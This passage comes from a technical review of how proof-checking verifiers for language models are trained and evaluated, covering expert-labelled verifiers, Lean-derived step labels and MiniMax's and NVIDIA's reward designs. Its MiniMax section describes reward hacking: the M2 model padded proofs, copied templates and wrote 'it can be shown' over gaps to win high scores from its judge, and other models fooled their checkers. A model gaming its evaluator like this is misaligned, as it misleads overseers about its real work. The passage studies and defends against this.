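| + extra expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% | 60.5% |
| + added correct proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% | 72.2% |
| + unanimity rule, eight passes | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, prompted | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6% | 61.6% |
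| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9% | 63.0% |

When trained with a reward for the verdict, like Heimdall's, the model caught more errors (TNR rose by 15.7 points) but rejected more valid proofs (TPR fell by 10.6 points). Much of the change therefore came from the model becoming stricter, as in NVIDIA's experiment.

Kong and colleagues then switched to a reward based on gpt-oss-120b's comparison of the verifier's analysis with the experts' notes. Unlike the rating from DeepSeek's meta-verifier, this reward also depends on whether the verifier found the errors that the experts found. The drawback is that every flawed proof in training needs an expert's analysis, not just a label.

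This reward raised balanced F1 by 2.6 points over the verdict-only reward. The percentages fit a test set of 34 valid and 60 flawed proofs, so the gain comes from rejecting about three more flawed proofs, which is too few to establish that rewarding reasons works better. The verifier found more errors, but the share of its correct rejections made for the right reasons barely changed. It was 83% before training, 81% with the verdict-only reward and 82% with the new one.

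Adding more expert labels lowered the verifier's score. Proofs on which the verifier's verdicts disagree usually contain an error, so the added data consisted mostly of flawed proofs. The verifier learned to reject too many proofs and accepted only 57% of the valid ones.

To restore the balance, Kong and colleagues added correct proofs to the training data. They had the models that wrote the flawed proofs repair them using the experts' suggestions. Strong models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the repairs, and about 1,200 passed. Training on these proofs raised TPR by almost 25 points and lowered TNR by less than three, making this by far the most valuable step.

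A better mix of labels is the obvious explanation, and it was also the remedy in *RL Tango* and *Critique to Verify*. But one might have expected balance alone to make the verifier more lenient towards flawed proofs too. I suspect it also helped that the data included both repaired proofs and their flawed originals. Each pair shares a topic and much of its wording, so the verifier can tell the two proofs apart only by what changed. The ablation doesn't separate this effect from that of balance. Adding unrelated correct proofs instead of repaired ones would have separated them.

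At this stage the verifier was better than the untrained model at both accepting valid proofs and rejecting flawed ones. Only becoming stricter or more lenient would have improved one and worsened the other. On this test, training did more than Mahdavi and colleagues found it did for their judge, which had learned from verdicts alone.

### Eight passes with the same blind spots

The last step applies the unanimity rule, so a proof fails if any of the eight passes rejects it. Huang and colleagues, who studied the rule itself, argue that there is usually a sound reason when a model reports an error, so one rejection should outweigh several acceptances. Majority voting barely improved the judge in their experiments.

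The rule helps more if different passes miss different errors. After the correct proofs were added, a single pass by the Shanghai verifier accepted 23% of the flawed proofs. If the passes erred independently, all eight would accept a flawed proof about eight times in a million (0.23⁸).

| | One pass | Eight passes, if independent | Eight passes, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs accepted | 23.0% | 0.0008% | 15.0% |
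| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19.3% | 79.4% |

The passes are far from independent. Nine of the 60 flawed proofs were accepted by all eight passes. A single pass accepts nearly 14 flawed proofs on average, so these nine account for about two-thirds of its false positives. Repetition helps only on the other 51, which a single pass accepts less than one time in ten.

The same dependence also limits how many valid proofs the rule rejects. One pass rejects about six of the 34 on average, and eight passes together reject seven, so the verifier seems to reject the same few valid proofs nearly every time. If the errors had been independent, the rule would have rejected four out of five valid proofs.

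Most of the verifier's mistakes therefore depend on the proof and not on chance, as Heimdall's persistent errors do. Running 64 passes, as DeepSeek does, instead of eight would catch only those of the nine proofs that the verifier sometimes rejects.

The rate could be higher or lower than 15% on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues favoured proofs on which the untrained model's verdicts varied. This tends to exclude both errors that the model always catches and errors that it always misses. The rate must be much lower for proofs by weak solvers, because the same system accepted only 2.2% of gpt-oss-120b's proofs of doctoral-level statements.

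One way to make the passes less alike is to have each look at something different. In the version of the rule Huang and colleagues recommend, a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. With GPT-5-mini and up to seven checks, this reduced the share of flawed olympiad proofs accepted from about 34% to 18%, but the share of correct proofs accepted (TPR) also fell, from 91.7% to 85.0%. They also had Gemini 3 Pro revise its proofs of the six IMO 2025 problems until the checks passed. Gemini earned 17 of 42 points with 12 identical checks and 22 with the varied checks, which used a quarter fewer tokens. Each figure comes from a single attempt at six problems, so the difference could be luck.

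Another option is to have a different model check the proof. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, reports that a model judges its own proofs poorly but another model's competently. Its selection method has a second model write eight critiques of the first model's proof. If the second model judges the proof correct in at most half of them, the method submits the second model's own proof instead. But different models can still miss the same error, as NVIDIA's system and its separate jury did at IMO 2026.

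### How much the win over GPT-5.5 means

The trained verifier, which has 35 billion parameters, had a final score of 82.1%, compared with 70.6% for GPT-5.5-xhigh, one of the strongest prompted judges of mid-2026.

Part of the verifier's lead comes from extra computation. Kong and colleagues describe eight passes only for their own verifier. For other models, their default is to average the scores of four separate responses without combining their verdicts. With one pass each, the lead shrinks to 8.5 points. Giving GPT-5.5 the unanimity rule probably wouldn't close the gap, because the model already rejects too many valid proofs and the rule would make it reject more.

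The test is also small. The final verifier accepted 27 of the 34 valid proofs, while GPT-5.5 accepted between 21 and 22 on average. The verifier rejected 51 of the 60 flawed proofs and GPT-5.5 rejected 48, so the verifier's total lead is eight or nine proofs. The 95% interval for the verifier's TPR is roughly 62% to 91%, which just includes GPT-5.5's 63.2%. These 34 valid proofs also seem to have been harder than usual for GPT-5.5, which accepted 78.9% of valid proofs in the full benchmark.

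The trained verifier may have had two further advantages. First, the prompt has room for a reference solution, but Kong and colleagues supply one only in their own system, so GPT-5.5 probably had to judge without it. In earlier studies, a reference solution usually helped strong judges only a little. The second advantage is a more serious concern. Kong and colleagues collected additional proofs of the benchmark's own problems for training. These did not include the 94 test proofs, but the verifier may have learned from other proofs of the same statements, with an expert's explanation of where they fail. This is acceptable for a verifier meant to grade new attempts at those problems, but the test results could overstate how well it would judge a proof of a statement it had never seen. Only a test on entirely new problems could show by how much.

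Even if the trained verifier's lead over GPT-5.5 is real, it may come largely from learning how strict these particular experts are. With one pass each, the trained verifier accepted 81.4% of the valid proofs and GPT-5.5 only 63.2%, but GPT-5.5 rejected slightly more of the flawed ones. Kong and colleagues report no test of GPT-5.5 with a more lenient prompt. Such a test would have been easy to run, and it was important because changing the prompt had almost the same effect as training in NVIDIA's experiment.

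The trained verifier's advantage is clearer in the graded reasons for its rejections. About 84% of its correct single-pass rejections gave the right reasons, compared with 75% of GPT-5.5's. A more lenient prompt might lead GPT-5.5 to accept more valid proofs, but wouldn't obviously help it identify the right error. However, the verifier was trained on the same experts' notes and with the same grader, which may have taught it to describe errors the way the experts do.

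## LeanPRM: training labels from a proof assistant, and a comparison with Claude and GPT models

The proof verifiers described so far were trained on human labels, which are expensive, or on labels from language models, which miss errors. In October 2026, researchers at three American universities published *LeanPRM*, which gets its labels from the proof assistant Lean.

Lean checks proofs written in its own formal language, in which each step has exactly one meaning. It accepts a step only if the step follows by fixed rules from what came before. Lean's users have built Mathlib, a library of definitions and proved theorems that new proofs can use. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Mathlib has over two million lines and covers most of undergraduate mathematics.

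### Why Lean doesn't replace a verifier

Before Lean can check a prose proof, someone has to translate it into Lean. This takes less expertise than it did when *LeanPRM* described it as expert work, because language models now write the code. Taylor, who had taken about ten hours of Lean classes, found translating a paper far from trivial in February 2026 but much easier by November. Mathematics that Mathlib doesn't cover is still hard to translate. In *AutoformBench*, Cabannes (2026) gave frontier models 341 advanced theorems with prose proofs to translate. Success depended mainly on whether a model could build the missing definitions and lemmas.

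A translation can also state the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers with n ≥ 3. This plausible-looking statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean would reject any proof of it, but would accept a correct proof of a true statement even if the author meant a different one. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

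Even with the right theorem, the translator may repair a faulty argument and so produce a valid Lean proof from a wrong prose proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns about this. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) calls a translation faithful if it reaches the conclusion in the same way as the prose, and notes that researchers have no precise test for faithfulness. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) checks students' proofs by translating them into Lean, and shows the students how it interpreted each step so that they can notice any changes to their argument.

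A verifier that reads prose avoids these problems because it checks the solution as written. LeanPRM therefore uses Lean only to make the training data.

### From Lean's errors to step labels

The team started with about 17,800 theorem statements already in Lean. For most of them, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a proof in numbered steps, each with a sentence of prose and a matching line of Lean. It had one attempt and never saw Lean's output, because with that feedback it would have fixed the mistakes that the verifier needs to learn from.

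Lean then checked the lines in order. If they all passed and a second model call confirmed that the prose matched them, every step got the label "correct". Otherwise, the first failing step and everything after it got the label "incorrect".

One proof was supposed to show that for every k ≥ 2 and every bound N, some number n above N divides the sum of the kth powers of its divisors. The proof used n = 1 and failed at the fourth step, because 1 isn't above every N. The fifth step, that 1 divides 1, is true but is still labelled "incorrect" because it comes after the failed step.

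A line of Lean can also fail when the mathematics is right. Another proof correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but cited the library's version in a form that Lean didn't accept. In the second call, the model uses Lean's error message to distinguish such cases from mathematical errors, and gets one chance to fix the syntax. The team removed every proof whose first remaining failure was purely formal. This left 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them incorrect, with 152,005 step labels in total.

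Every step after the first failure is labeled "incorrect", so a proof's labels show only where the first error is, if there is one. That is less information than the number of labels suggests, but still much more than a verdict. Guessing the verdict was enough under ProofVerifier's reward, whereas here a verifier that guesses that a proof is wrong must also guess which of its steps, 14 on average, is the first to fail.

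The verifier could have learned another shortcut, which was to judge a proof by its source. Three-quarters of the proofs in one large collection are incorrect, compared with 6% in the other, so a verifier that only recognized the collection could be right 84% of the time. The team repeated the rarer kind of proof within each collection until correct and incorrect proofs were equally common. This removes the shortcut, but each of the few incorrect proofs in the second collection appears about 17 times.

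### How many of the flagged steps are really wrong

The team had Claude Opus 5 judge 30 flagged steps from each of several error classes. It judged 77% to 93% of the steps in the formal classes sound, so the team removed those classes. But it also judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds in inequalities.

These two classes account for about half of the incorrect proofs in the final data. Across the combined samples, 26 of 60 steps were counted as sound (95% interval roughly 31% to 57%). Opus 5 may have overlooked some real errors, but *LeanPRM* says most of these steps were correct and their Lean lines failed for formal reasons. Training on such steps rewards the verifier for rejecting sound mathematics.

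### A reward for every step

The verifier reasons about the proof, labels each step and gives an overall verdict. Training uses GRPO. Let C be the share of the correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and I the share of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If the proof contains an error, the reward is

0.7 × C × I + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong).

For a correct proof, C × I is replaced by 1 if the verifier approves every step and by 0 otherwise. A verdict that contradicts the step labels receives no reward.

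*LeanPRM*'s example is a six-step proof in which steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 earns 0.65. The table lists some other answers.

| Steps flagged | C | I | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | right | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.75 | 1 | right | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 1 | 0.5 | right | 0.65 |
| all six | 0 | 1 | right | 0.30 |
| none | 1 | 0 | wrong | 0 |

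Multiplying C by I makes constant answers fail. If the step reward were the share of correct labels, approving all six steps would score 0.67, and even more on a long proof with a late error. With the product, approving everything earns nothing on a flawed proof, and flagging everything earns only the 0.3 for the verdict unless the first step is wrong.

Unlike DeepSeek's reward, this one doesn't depend on the verifier's reasons, so the verifier can be rewarded for flagging the right step for a bad reason. But it still has to find the right step, and checking that doesn't require a meta-verifier during training.

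### The same training budget on different data

The team trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 500 updates each. One learned from Lean's labels and another from the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. A third learned to solve 19,200 problems with known answers, without any practice at judging. The main tests were:

- **LeanPRM-Bench**, 200 held-out proofs from the same pipeline, half of them correct. A judge gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly.
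- **Hard2Verify**, for which Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems. A solution is correct only if the experts accepted every step.
- **IMO-GradingBench**, from Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, with 1,000 human-graded proofs of 30 olympiad problems. The LeanPRM team counted only full marks as correct, which about 30% of the proofs received.
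- ***ProcessBench***, 3,400 solutions to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. The judge has to name the earliest wrong step or say that there is none.

The scores for Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are balanced accuracy, and those for *ProcessBench* are balanced F1.

| Judge | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | *ProcessBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
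| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Trained on human step labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 83.0 |
| Trained on Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 71.7 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 80.3 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 84.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 78.3 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 75.3 | 85.5 | 83.2 | 79.8 |

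A verifier that approved every step would score 50 on LeanPRM-Bench, slightly more than the untrained model did. The Lean-trained verifier scored 74.7, so it must have labelled every step correctly in at least 49 of the 100 flawed proofs. For the verifier trained on human labels, the minimum is about 21.

Training the model to solve problems raised its accuracy on new problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but left its LeanPRM-Bench score unchanged and lowered its scores on the other tests. So the verifier's gains don't come from reinforcement learning on mathematics in general. A better solver also doesn't automatically become a better verifier, at least at this model size and after this much training. The comparison is slightly unfair to the solver because only the verifiers were trained to use the required output format.

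It is less clear that Lean's labels are better than human ones. The human labels are for short solutions with final answers, while Lean's are for proofs, and most of the tests use proofs. *LeanPRM* acknowledges that the team didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so the advantage could come largely from training on proofs.

Some of the improvement on Hard2Verify came from producing readable labels, not from checking proofs better. Always giving the same verdict would score 50, but the untrained model scored 37.1 because answers without readable labels counted as wrong. Pandit and colleagues tested the larger Qwen3-8B with their own prompt and up to 32,000 tokens of output, and it scored 77.6 without training. In the LeanPRM team's test, the same model scored 52.4 before training and 66.7 after. A different prompt and a higher output limit therefore raised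 this model's score more than training did.

On *ProcessBench*, the Lean-trained verifier hardly improved. This test counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, whereas Lean requires a justification for every step. In a longer run, the number of solutions in which the verifier objected too early rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379. The training data changed partway through, so the counts aren't strictly comparable, but the rise suggests that the verifier was becoming stricter, as NVIDIA's judge did.

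### A small verifier against prompted frontier models

On LeanPRM-Bench, the small verifier beat Claude Sonnet 5 and came within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed the four commercial models by 8 to 13 points on Hard2Verify and by 14 to 19 points on IMO-GradingBench. A longer run with partly different data reached 79.0 on Hard2Verify, close to Opus 5, and 71.8 on IMO-GradingBench, still well behind every commercial model.

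The verifier trained on human labels was also most competitive on familiar material. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on *ProcessBench*, whose solutions resemble its training data, but was far behind on the proof tests. This pattern makes the Shanghai verifier's lead over GPT-5.5 on proofs from its own benchmark less surprising.

On 26 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench, the answers of all four commercial models differed from the benchmark's label. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such proof. The models may share weaknesses, but some of the benchmark's labels are also questionable.

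One of the 26 proofs concerns 1985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. The task is to show that four of them multiply to a fourth power. There are nine primes below 26, so the numbers fall into 2⁹ = 512 types, according to which primes divide them an odd number of times. Two numbers of the same type multiply to a square. The fifth step is to set aside such pairs one by one, to show that n numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 pairs. Lean labels this step "incorrect", but the prose argument is sound, because any 513 numbers include two of the same type.

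The gap is in the sixth step, which counts the square roots of the pairs' products as if they were all different, although two pairs can have the same product. In the Lean version, the fifth step already makes this stronger claim, which may be why that step failed. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at the sixth step. That seems right for the prose, but it counts as wrong on the benchmark, while the verifier from the longer run gets credit for flagging the fifth step.

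Another of the 26 proofs stops before its conclusion. The pipeline labels the last step of such a proof "incorrect", even though this step only introduces a symbol for a sum. A verifier can learn this convention in training, while a prompted judge has to guess it. The labels from the longer run's verifier exactly matched the benchmark's on 8 of the 26 proofs.

That verifier also missed errors that the commercial models caught. In one proof, a claimed algebraic identity had the wrong coefficient on one term. All four commercial models and the verifier trained on human labels flagged the error, but the verifier from the longer run accepted the whole proof.

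### Picking one proof out of sixteen

LeanPRM also tests how well the 500-update verifiers choose among 16 proofs of the same problem from IMO-GradingBench. The Lean-trained verifier picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The verifier trained on human labels reached 33.2%. Its choices were nearly random because it accepted about 79% of all proofs.

The Lean-trained verifier's result is lower than its balanced accuracy would suggest. If 30% of the proofs are correct, a balanced accuracy of 66.4% implies that at least 39% of the accepted proofs are correct. Part of that accuracy may come from accepting proofs of easy problems and rejecting proofs of hard ones, the shortcut that Heimdall's filter was meant to remove. That shortcut doesn't help when all the proofs are of the same problem. The result could also be lower because some problems have almost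 no correct proofs.

### Structure without Lean

Lean proofs are easy to check partly because they consist of separate pieces with explicit assumptions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) keeps this structure but writes the pieces in prose, so it doesn't need Mathlib to cover the subject. A language model divides a proof into modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, then checks each module separately, taking the results it cites as given. Another call decides which reported errors matter. The method needs no training and can be run several times under the unanimity rule.

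In one olympiad proof, an early lemma shows that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later module uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero elements have the same sign, but the set could contain 1 and −2. The mismatch is easier to notice when the later module has to state its premises.

With GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, the modular method and ordinary prompting both found about 90% of the wrong steps after repeated runs, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. Its advantage was larger on 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected, where it also found more of the errors than ordinary prompting did. As with Lean, the translation can change the argument, so an optional step compares the modules with the original proof and corrects any differences.

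## MiniMax: what happens when a model is trained to satisfy a verifier

Most of the tests so far measured how well a verifier judges a fixed set of solutions. But when a verifier supplies the reward for training a solver, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, the solver learns to write more of whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong proofs. A test on fixed solutions can't measure the verifier's accuracy on the proofs the solver writes later in training.

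Suppose a solver can't prove a certain theorem. In 99% of its attempts the verifier finds the error, and in the other 1% the solver covers the gap with a phrase that the verifier always accepts. The verifier is right 99% of the time on this problem. If GRPO trains the solver on groups of 16 attempts, about 15% of the groups will contain at least one accepted proof. When a group has only one accepted proof, that proof's advantage is 3.9, because GRPO gives the most weight to rare successes. Nothing else earns a reward, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every attempt contains it, the verifier's accuracy on this problem is zero, although the verifier hasn't changed.

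False negatives, where the verifier rejects valid proofs, slow the solver's learning but don't reward it for bad proofs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore considers false positives more directly connected to reward hacking.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that a flaw can spread only if the solver sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. Testing the judge before training checks only the second condition. In that study, only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 responses matched any of 14 families of tricks. That was too few for hacking to spread, so the researchers planted tricks to study them. A longer run samples far more responses, so a short trial without hacking is weak evidence that a long run will be safe.

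### The M2 run

*MaxProof*, a blog post by the Chinese company MiniMax about training its M3 model, describes reward hacking in the earlier M2 model. MiniMax trained M2 to write proofs using rewards from a simple judge with a single rubric. M2 seemed to keep improving until MiniMax compared its training scores with those from an independent scorer.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
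| High training score but low independent score | 2.9% of proofs | 8.0% of proofs |
| Length of the visible proof | 3,500 characters | 10,000 characters |
| Proofs that open with "To prove" or "To solve" | about 80% | 10% |
| Proofs that open with "We are given" | 10% | 90% |

Here a high score is at least 0.7 out of 1, and a low one is at most 0.3. Templates such as numbered step headings and a "Verification" section also spread to 70–80% of the proofs. A longer proof is more likely to contain the keywords in a rubric, and familiar headings make it look like an ideal answer. At the hardest steps of a proof, M2 also wrote phrases such as "it can be shown" instead of giving an argument. MiniMax found these gaps easy to spot by hand, but the judge sometimes gave such proofs high scores.

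MiniMax calls the 8.0% a false positive rate, but it is a share of all proofs, not of the wrong ones. It could have risen simply because M2 was getting high scores more often, even if the judge had stayed just as reliable. MiniMax doesn't report how often M2 got high scores, though it concludes that the mathematics wasn't really improving.

The 8.0% probably also leaves out many flawed proofs. According to an unsigned online summary of the paper *MaxProof*, an expert judge assessed 30 proofs with perfect training scores and found 17% correct, 50% partially correct and 33% incorrect. A partially correct proof could easily score above 0.3 with the independent scorer, which would exclude it from the 8.0%.

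The M2 judge was much simpler than the trained verifiers in earlier sections, so it is only an analogy for them. A verifier that has learned to check proofs at length should be harder to fool with headings and stock phrases. But style can still affect a trained verifier's judgments, as ProofVerifier's results on rewritten proofs showed.

### Stronger judges and independent checks

A stronger judge reduces reward hacking but doesn't end it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training against GPT-4o-mini with training against the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, on medical and scientific questions. A panel of three other models checked whether the responses met the rubric criteria the judge had credited. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, gives the results for medicine. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria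 that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, that share didn't grow, but some of the new credits were wrong throughout. Judges working without the rubric also preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so even an accurate judge can reward the wrong thing if the rubric is poor.

An independent scorer can be fooled too. In *Checking the Checkers*, models trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the "gold" judge meant to check the results. If M2 learned any such tricks, MiniMax's independent scorer would have missed them.

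*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. This is compatible with what happened to M2, because errors that fall at random on good and bad answers largely cancel out over many examples, whereas an error that the solver can trigger at will is rewarded repeatedly. The study also had no dedicated test for reward hacking. In its experiments on legal and financial questions, responses roughly doubled in length with every verifier, to about 4,900 tokens, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the added text was useful detail or padding. M2's longer proofs are a reason to look for reward hacking, but they don't establish that it occurred.

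MiniMax describes reward hacking as a slow drift in how a model writes, which a single test of the judge can't reveal. To detect it, MiniMax now tracks nine signals on a dashboard, including the gap between training and evaluation scores, the spread of templates and openings, and the frequency of hand-waving.

### Taking the lowest of three scores

For M3, which it described in June 2026, MiniMax prioritized avoiding false positives over average accuracy. It considered its own models too weak at verification to supply the reward, so it mainly used the latest frontier models as judges. Each proof goes through four stages.

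1. Simple rules give a score of zero to malformed outputs, such as excessively long solutions or reasoning that the model never turned into a proof.
2. A model rewrites the remaining proofs in a common format, so that a particular style can't earn extra reward.
3. Three differently configured judges score each proof from 0 to 1. They draw on more than one model, and they include judges that follow a marking scheme and judges that look for errors without one.
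4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

In the second stage, a model that tidies up a proof may also fill in a missing step. MiniMax describes a similar problem with verifiers, which can "ghostwrite" an incomplete proof into a perfect one. For its later search system, MiniMax told the verifier to separate what the proof states from what the verifier has inferred, and reports that this brought some of the largest gains.

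An example with made-up scores shows how taking the minimum differs from averaging.

| Proof | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, standard method | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, but polished | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| Valid, unusual method | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.3 |

With averaging, the polished wrong proof earns 0.70, as much as the valid proof with the unusual method. With the minimum, the wrong proof would have to fool all three judges to earn that much, but the valid proof earns only 0.3 because one judge couldn't follow it. If this happens regularly, the solver will learn to avoid unusual methods even when they work.

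This is the unanimity rule applied to scores, and it likewise rejects more valid proofs. If each of the three judges independently rejected 10% of valid proofs, together they would reject 27%. But a wrong proof gets through only if all three judges miss its errors. Because the judges use different models and instructions, this should happen less often than with the Shanghai verifier's eight passes, which all came from one model.

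Scores between 0 and 1 also introduce noise. If all the proofs in a group score between 0.50 and 0.52, GRPO's formula scales these differences into advantages as large as if some proofs had failed completely and others had succeeded completely. MiniMax uses a different algorithm, CISPO, but still treats such differences as mostly noise and discards groups whose scores vary too little.

MiniMax acknowledges that the whole process rejects more correct proofs and noticeably slows training, but doesn't say by how much. It also gives no figure for M3 to compare with M2's 8.0%, so readers can't tell from its post how well the design worked or which stage helped most.

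*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes keeping the imperfect verifier, auditing a sample of responses for correctness, and using the results to correct the direction of training. In a test on a language model, the verifier's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this trend. Reliable audits of olympiad proofs, however, would require experts.

### A verifier trained on the judges' output

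While M3 was learning to write proofs, the judges produced a large number of verdicts and error reports. MiniMax used these to train a separate verifier. It analyses the key steps of a proof, lists any errors, and chooses one of four verdicts: no errors, minor gaps, has errors, or fundamentally wrong. The reward is

0.7 × error score + 0.3 × verdict score.

The error score depends on whether the listed errors match those the judges reported. On a flawed proof, a verifier that gives the right verdict but lists the wrong errors earns at most 0.3. MiniMax chose this reward because a verifier trained on verdicts alone might learn to classify proofs by their surface features.

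MiniMax calls the labels "golden", although models produced them. Each label comes from the lowest of the judges' scores. Whether the verifier learns the judges' excessive strictness depends on whether the judges keep making the same objection. Suppose each of the three judges wrongly faults a certain kind of valid proof 25% of the time. If they err independently, 58% of these proofs are labeled as flawed. If the reward depends only on the verdict, the verifier would do best to reject all of these proofs, even though each judge accepts 75% of them.

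The error score changes this. A verifier that reports no errors in these proofs earns full reward on 42% of them, an average of 0.42. One that always reports a fault earns an average of 0.17 for its verdicts, so to do better it must also match the judges' objection on more than about 35% of the proofs. It can do that only if the judges keep raising the same objection rather than random ones. The verifier is therefore likely to learn the judges' recurring false objections and ignore the occasional ones.

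Errors that all the judges miss are a bigger problem, as they were for the automatic labels of ProofVerifier and DeepSeekMath-V2. M3 wrote the proofs while it was being trained to satisfy the same judges, so such errors may have become more common during training, as they apparently did with M2.

MiniMax also balanced the four verdicts in the training data. If this made them equally common, only a quarter of the proofs were labelled "no errors". The Shanghai verifier became too strict when Kong and colleagues added mostly flawed proofs to its training data, and MiniMax's verifier could have become too strict for the same reason. MiniMax's post doesn't report the verifier's TPR or TNR, or compare it with the frontier models that labelled its training data, so there is no evidence that the verifier grades proofs better than those models do.

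### The contest scores

MiniMax trained a third model to repair flawed proofs, then combined all three abilities in M3. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that M3 scored 35 of 42 points on IMO 2025 and 36 of 42 on USAMO 2026, both above the human gold-medal threshold.

These are scores for a whole search system. In a typical configuration, M3 writes 32 proofs for each problem and checks each one four times. It then repairs or rewrites the most promising proofs for up to ten rounds. The search stops early once two proofs have passed all their checks. It requires two because a single perfect score could be a false positive. A knockout tournament picks the final proof, with three votes on each comparison.

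According to Engineer's Codex, a newsletter on software engineering, M3 scored 27 and 26 points with one attempt per problem, so the search added eight and ten points. It could have added more on USAMO Problem 2, where the search found a proof worth six points out of seven but the tournament chose one worth two, according to the online summary of *MaxProof*. The contest scores don't measure the verifier's accuracy alone, because they also depend on how well M3 writes, repairs and chooses proofs.

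NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which also used a search system, matched M3's 35 points on IMO 2025 and scored 41 on USAMO 2026, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

### How NVIDIA rewarded its proofs

For *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, NVIDIA trained a version of Nemotron 3 Ultra to write better proofs. It used 9,597 problems that the model had solved in one to three of four attempts, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The training data contains only the problems. According to NVIDIA's documentation for the model, *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math RL*, the rewards were calculated during training. NVIDIA set aside 16 of the 272 computing nodes for judging, so a model evidently supplied the rewards, but the paper's account of the training doesn't name it.

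NVIDIA therefore faced the same risk as MiniMax, but it reports no reward hacking. During training, it had GPT-5.5 grade the model's proofs of 133 other problems, and these grades rose along with the training reward. This is evidence against a failure like M2's, where the training scores rose without a matching improvement in the mathematics. It doesn't rule out errors that GPT-5.5 also misses, and NVIDIA doesn't report whether the proofs became longer or more uniform.

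On four IMO 2026 problems, the search found proofs that received 16 accepting verdicts out of 16, and all four earned full marks. It found no such proof for Problem 3 or Problem 6, the two problems whose scores the separate jury overestimated. That jury was strict too, since it used the lowest of three scores, but taking the minimum can't correct an error that every judge makes.
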